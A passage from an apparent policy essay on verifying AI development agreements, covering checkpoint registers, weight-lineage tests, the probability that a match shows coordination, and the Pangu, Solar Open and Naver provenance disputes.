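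The missing branch might also leave evidence in the merged model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history, so if the company released the average of the two branches, it would have to explain where those weights came from. A lineage test wouldn't be enough to check the explanation, because a fine-tuned copy of the registered branch would also match that branch. The transcript is more useful, because an average passed off as ordinary training might fail the memorisation test. Choi and colleagues made artificial checkpoints by averaging two genuine ones in different proportions, and these failed because they hadn't memorised the data just before them as genuine checkpoints usually do. Since averaging is common and usually innocent, this is a reason to give merges their own entry in the register.

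### Fitting the register into a wider inspection system

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that reported work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that there are no hidden clusters of chips. A register with lineage tests helps mainly with the first two. For the third, Baker and colleagues propose comparing measured electricity use with the reported computations, and for the fourth, tracking chips from the factory onwards. A violator would cheat in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it in the weakest of the four tasks, and better lineage tests would add little if hidden clusters were easy to keep.

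*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Governments can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspected country's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's permission, and chip tracking and automatic reporting need agreement on hardware. The seed register would belong with developer inspections, which in this scheme already include audits of training transcripts. The paper also discusses short-notice inspections, modelled on those for chemical weapons. These could secure a branch's weights before anyone had time to alter them.

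A register could start before the more ambitious technology is ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests beginning with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, and a list of checkpoint hashes would be a simple form of both. Its brief gives expert estimates for hardware that could verify AI work between rival states, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This seems right for a lineage test, because inspectors who can bring two sets of weights into one guarded room don't need a zero-knowledge proof.

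Inspectors would still have to find the second set. Wasil and colleagues list developing AI inside an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer as a way to avoid developer inspections. To detect this, inspectors would have to rely on the other methods, particularly whistleblowers, who might know that a second branch exists even if they have never seen its weights.

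## What a shared ancestor proves about coordination

If inspectors find a second set of weights that matches the first, they know that the two models have a common ancestor, but not how the two developers came to use it. Thakur and Khoury point out that their lineage score is the same in both directions, so inspectors need other records to work out which model came first. Another test, from Zhang and Goldstein's *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), can't yet determine which two of three related models are closest, or what their last common ancestor looked like.

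There are at least five ways for two models to end up with the same ancestor:

- Two developers plan it. They agree on a seed checkpoint and train separate branches, perhaps to average them later.
- One organisation reuses its own work, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3.1 from an earlier model. Outsiders can't always reconstruct such a product line. Zhang and Goldstein could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B continues from Qwen2-7B.
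- Strangers download the same public model. SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B also contains layers from Mistral-7B. The two teams had no need to be in contact.
- One developer privately licenses its weights to another.
- Someone leaks or steals a checkpoint. Anyone who retrained Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, would have a relative of every other descendant of Llama 2 70B.

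Two models can match without any shared training. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Their test linked the models that had the same seed, although one model in each pair was trained on web text and the other on mathematics. Two strangers who run the same published training code without changing its default seed could therefore produce matching models by accident, at least if the architecture is the same.

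### How common shared ancestry is

Many published models are related. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 major open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and the derivatives that other people make from them. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% from Meta's Llama. The chance that two of that month's derivatives, picked at random, both came from Qwen is 0.69², or about 48%.

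The chance that they had a common ancestor is lower, because a family contains many checkpoints. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models. But a single checkpoint can also have many descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family that developers made from the public Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint by fine-tuning and merging. These models form 10,153 related pairs. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes an IBM model with 146 derivatives.

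About a third of the model pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested were related, but they chose the models partly for their known relationships, so this fraction isn't an estimate of how common related pairs are among models in general.

None of these figures gives the rate an inspector needs. Lambert and Brand miss undeclared descent because they rely on a label that uploaders add to say which model they started from. Small models, those with under 10 billion weights, also account for about three quarters of the downloads in their data, whereas inspectors would mostly compare models close to a compute threshold. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those larger models began as someone else's checkpoint.

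### From a match to a probability

The same match can be weak or strong evidence of coordination, depending on how often uncoordinated models match. Let c be the share of model pairs whose developers coordinated, and m the share of all other pairs that match anyway. If every coordinated pair matches, Bayes' theorem gives

chance of coordination after a match = c / (c + (1 − c) × m)

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 pairs of models, or 100, are coordinated, and that all 100 match. If 30% of the other 9,900 pairs also match because their developers used a public seed, that adds 2,970 matches. Only 100 of the 3,070 matching pairs are coordinated, so a matching pair has about a 3% chance of being coordinated.

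Now suppose that the seed was never published and only 0.1% of the other pairs match. That adds about 10 matches to the 100 coordinated ones, and the chance rises to 91%. These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on both of them:

| Share of pairs that are coordinated | Public seed, 30% of others match | Unpublished seed, 0.1% of others match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 50% |
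| 0.01% | 0.03% | 9% |

A figure of 1% is high for pairs picked at random, since it would mean about 5,000 coordinated pairs among 1,000 models. It is more realistic for pairs that inspectors already have some reason to suspect.

A more accurate lineage test would not raise the 3%. A p-value below 10^−308 practically rules out a chance resemblance, but the 2,970 uncoordinated pairs in the example resemble each other because they really do share an ancestor.

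A stolen seed checkpoint leaves the same similarities in the weights as one that two developers agreed to share. The 91% chance of coordination therefore depends on assuming that theft, leaks and private licences are rare. If such cases raised the share of uncoordinated pairs that match from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of coordination would fall to 50%.

Neither figure shows an intent to merge. Two subsidiaries of one company might build a medical model and a coding model from the same private checkpoint and sell them separately. If developers had planned to average the weights of one in ten coordinated pairs, the chance that they had planned this for a matching pair would be about 9% with an unpublished seed and 0.3% with a public one.

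### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights to create a larger mixture-of-experts model, then training the new model further.

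The group's evidence is in Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For each layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), they computed the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely the values are spread. This gave them four lists of numbers per model, each running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled every list to the same mean and spread, then correlated Pangu's lists with Qwen's:

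| Matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen. As a check, they looked at a model that Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a smaller one and found that the pattern had largely survived.

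A test that matches hidden units uses much more information than this. A model with 48 layers gives only 48 numbers for each type of matrix, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two lists that merely rise together can have a very high correlation. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, far too few to show that fewer than one in a thousand pairs of unrelated models score above 0.9.

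Zhang and Goldstein report that, in a later comparison, the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeafBench, the benchmark of model pairs mentioned earlier. But they note that LeafBench has no pruned or enlarged models, and the accusation against Huawei was about an enlarged one. The correlation with Qwen is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle where Pangu came from.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, a Reuters report in The Star, 2025). The lab also described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, which a lineage test would not detect. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared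 from GitHub.

The denial doesn't settle the question any more than the correlation does, because a developer can train on its own chips from any starting weights. In February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". They caution that their method can provide evidence of copying but is not designed for making direct accusations.

Even a proven match would be weak evidence of coordination. Alibaba had already published Qwen2.5-14B, so Huawei could have used it without Alibaba's knowledge. The match would only contradict Huawei's account of how it trained Pangu.

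### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The South Korean case began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the AI company Sionic AI, claimed that the startup Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme to build a national foundation model, and the rules excluded fine-tuned foreign models.

Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, as Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports. These weights are multipliers, one for each number in the residual stream. Developers normally initialize them all to 1 instead of to random values, so even independent models start training with similar LayerNorm weights.

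A small example shows the problem. Suppose one model's multipliers are (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and another's are (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. But if we subtract the mean from each list first, which gives the Pearson correlation, the result is −0.5. The lists are similar only in that all their values are close to 1. More generally, if two long lists vary independently around the same mean, and s is their standard deviation divided by that mean, their cosine similarity is about

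1 / (1 + s²)

That equals Ko's figure of 96.8% when s is about 0.18, so two unrelated models could reach it if their multipliers typically differed from the mean by about 18%.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, which the company also streamed online. According to Digital Today, he argued that high similarity between LayerNorm weights is normal in independent models, and he showed training logs and checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage also calculated Pearson correlations and found no shared pattern.

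Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% is therefore completely different from other models. The 0.0004% figure is a good objection to Ko's method, because Ko had compared only about 400,000 of 100 billion weights. But it is not evidence about the rest, which Ko had not compared.

Kim also pointed out that the two tokenisers share only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000. But a different tokeniser doesn't prove that a model is independent. Zhang and Goldstein removed the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) from a small Qwen model, gave the model another developer's tokeniser and trained it further. Their test found no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was 10^−4750.

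The training logs were more relevant. With a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of about 12.2. A run from random weights should start near that level and improve gradually. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage's logs showed a high initial loss that fell over time. A trained model with a new tokeniser might also start with a high loss, but its loss would probably fall faster. Intermediate checkpoints help distinguish the two cases, especially if inspectors can rerun some of the training between them.

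Ko apologised on 2 January. He accepted that similar layer values were not enough to conclude that the models shared weights, and that he had raised the suspicion without rigorously verifying it.

### South Korea's from-scratch rule

The ministry running the programme required each team to start from newly initialised weights and document the training, but allowed published architectures and open-source tools. It was not asking whether anyone had coordinated. Ten outside experts reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry announced the results on 15 January, and Upstage advanced to the next round.

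Naver Cloud's model, by contrast, contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, which turns images into numbers the rest of the model can use. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the two companies' encoders had a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, and the similarity remained, which rules out the explanation that applied to Solar Open.

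Naver also admitted using the encoder, as Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported. The ministry disqualified the company because it had not retrained the encoder from new weights. On scores alone, Naver would have advanced, according to The Asia Business Daily. (The ministry described the encoder as unmodified, although an exact copy would have a similarity of 100%. The reports don't explain the difference.)

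Naver confirmed the match, but there was no sign of coordination with Alibaba. Naver had used an openly available component whose licence allowed it. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, questioned whether starting from scratch should matter so much. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, he argued that what counts is the right to modify and operate the model independently.

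A rule that developers must train their models from scratch is much easier to enforce than a rule against coordination, because inspectors only have to show that the weights came from somewhere else. It doesn't matter whether the developer bought them, stole them or downloaded them legally.

### Evidence that would strengthen a match

Inspectors who need to show coordination can combine a match with other evidence. In the public-seed example, the odds of coordination after a match are 100 to 2,970, or about 1 to 30. If they also find something that is 50 times as common among coordinated pairs as among other matching pairs, the odds become 50 to 30, a probability of 63%.

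Evidence of coordination has to distinguish two branches from other pairs that share an ancestor. Identical tokenisers add little, because a branch usually inherits its tokeniser and architecture from the seed checkpoint, whoever trains it. Settings that each developer has to choose afresh are more informative, such as an unusual schedule of step sizes or the random seed that fixes the data order. Even these can match without coordination if both developers copied a published recipe.

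**An unpublished seed.** Inspectors can compare both models with every public model they can get. If the two match each other and nothing else, the seed was probably private. This is harder to establish if the private seed itself descends from a public model, because both models will then match the public one too. By the earlier estimate, two descendants that had each drifted as far as CodeLlama, in unrelated directions, would have a similarity of about 0.11. A score of 0.5 would suggest that they shared further training after branching from the public model, but it could also mean that both developers trained on similar data, so inspectors would need to compare the data as well.

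Similar start dates among branches are stronger evidence of coordination if the seed was private. When a popular public model comes out, many unconnected developers start working with it at once. Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5.

Training one branch on mathematics and another on code is weak evidence of coordination, because many companies build such specialists. Two training sets that divide one collection exactly, with no overlap, are much harder to explain without coordination. If two developers each picked 10 documents at random from the same 20, the chance of no overlap would be 1 in 184,756, and for millions of documents it is practically zero. If both developers had registered a hash of every training example, inspectors could check for overlap without reading the data. But finding overlap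 would not rule out coordination, since branches trained on the same data mixture can also work well when averaged.

A seed checkpoint with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and more with the optimiser's state, so copying it between companies may leave network logs, storage records or a courier's receipt. Theft also involves a transfer, but usually in one direction, so it would be an unlikely explanation if the second company later sent its finished branch back to the first. Contracts, payments and messages between staff could also show that both sides had agreed to the exchange.

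A later model descended from both branches is the most direct evidence of a merge, but an ordinary lineage test isn't enough to establish that descent, because any third branch of the same seed would also match both models. Inspectors would have to check whether the later model contains the changes made separately in each branch.

Call the branches A and B and the later model C. If C is their equal average, then

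C − A = ½(B − A)

The differences C − A and B − A point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. If C is a third branch that drifted just as far from the seed, but in an unrelated direction, the three models form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at A is 60 degrees and the similarity is 0.5. This comparison doesn't require the seed checkpoint, but all three models must have their units in the same order.

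Further training makes the result less clear. If the developer trains the average until it has moved in a new direction by the same distance each branch had moved from the seed, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.58. That is close to the 0.5 expected of an ordinary third branch, so inspectors would have a much better chance of detecting the merge with a checkpoint saved soon after it.

Confirming that a model is an average of two branches doesn't show who merged them. If both branches were public, anyone could have downloaded and merged them, as hobbyists often do with published models. If neither branch was released, whoever merged them must have had access to both companies' weights.
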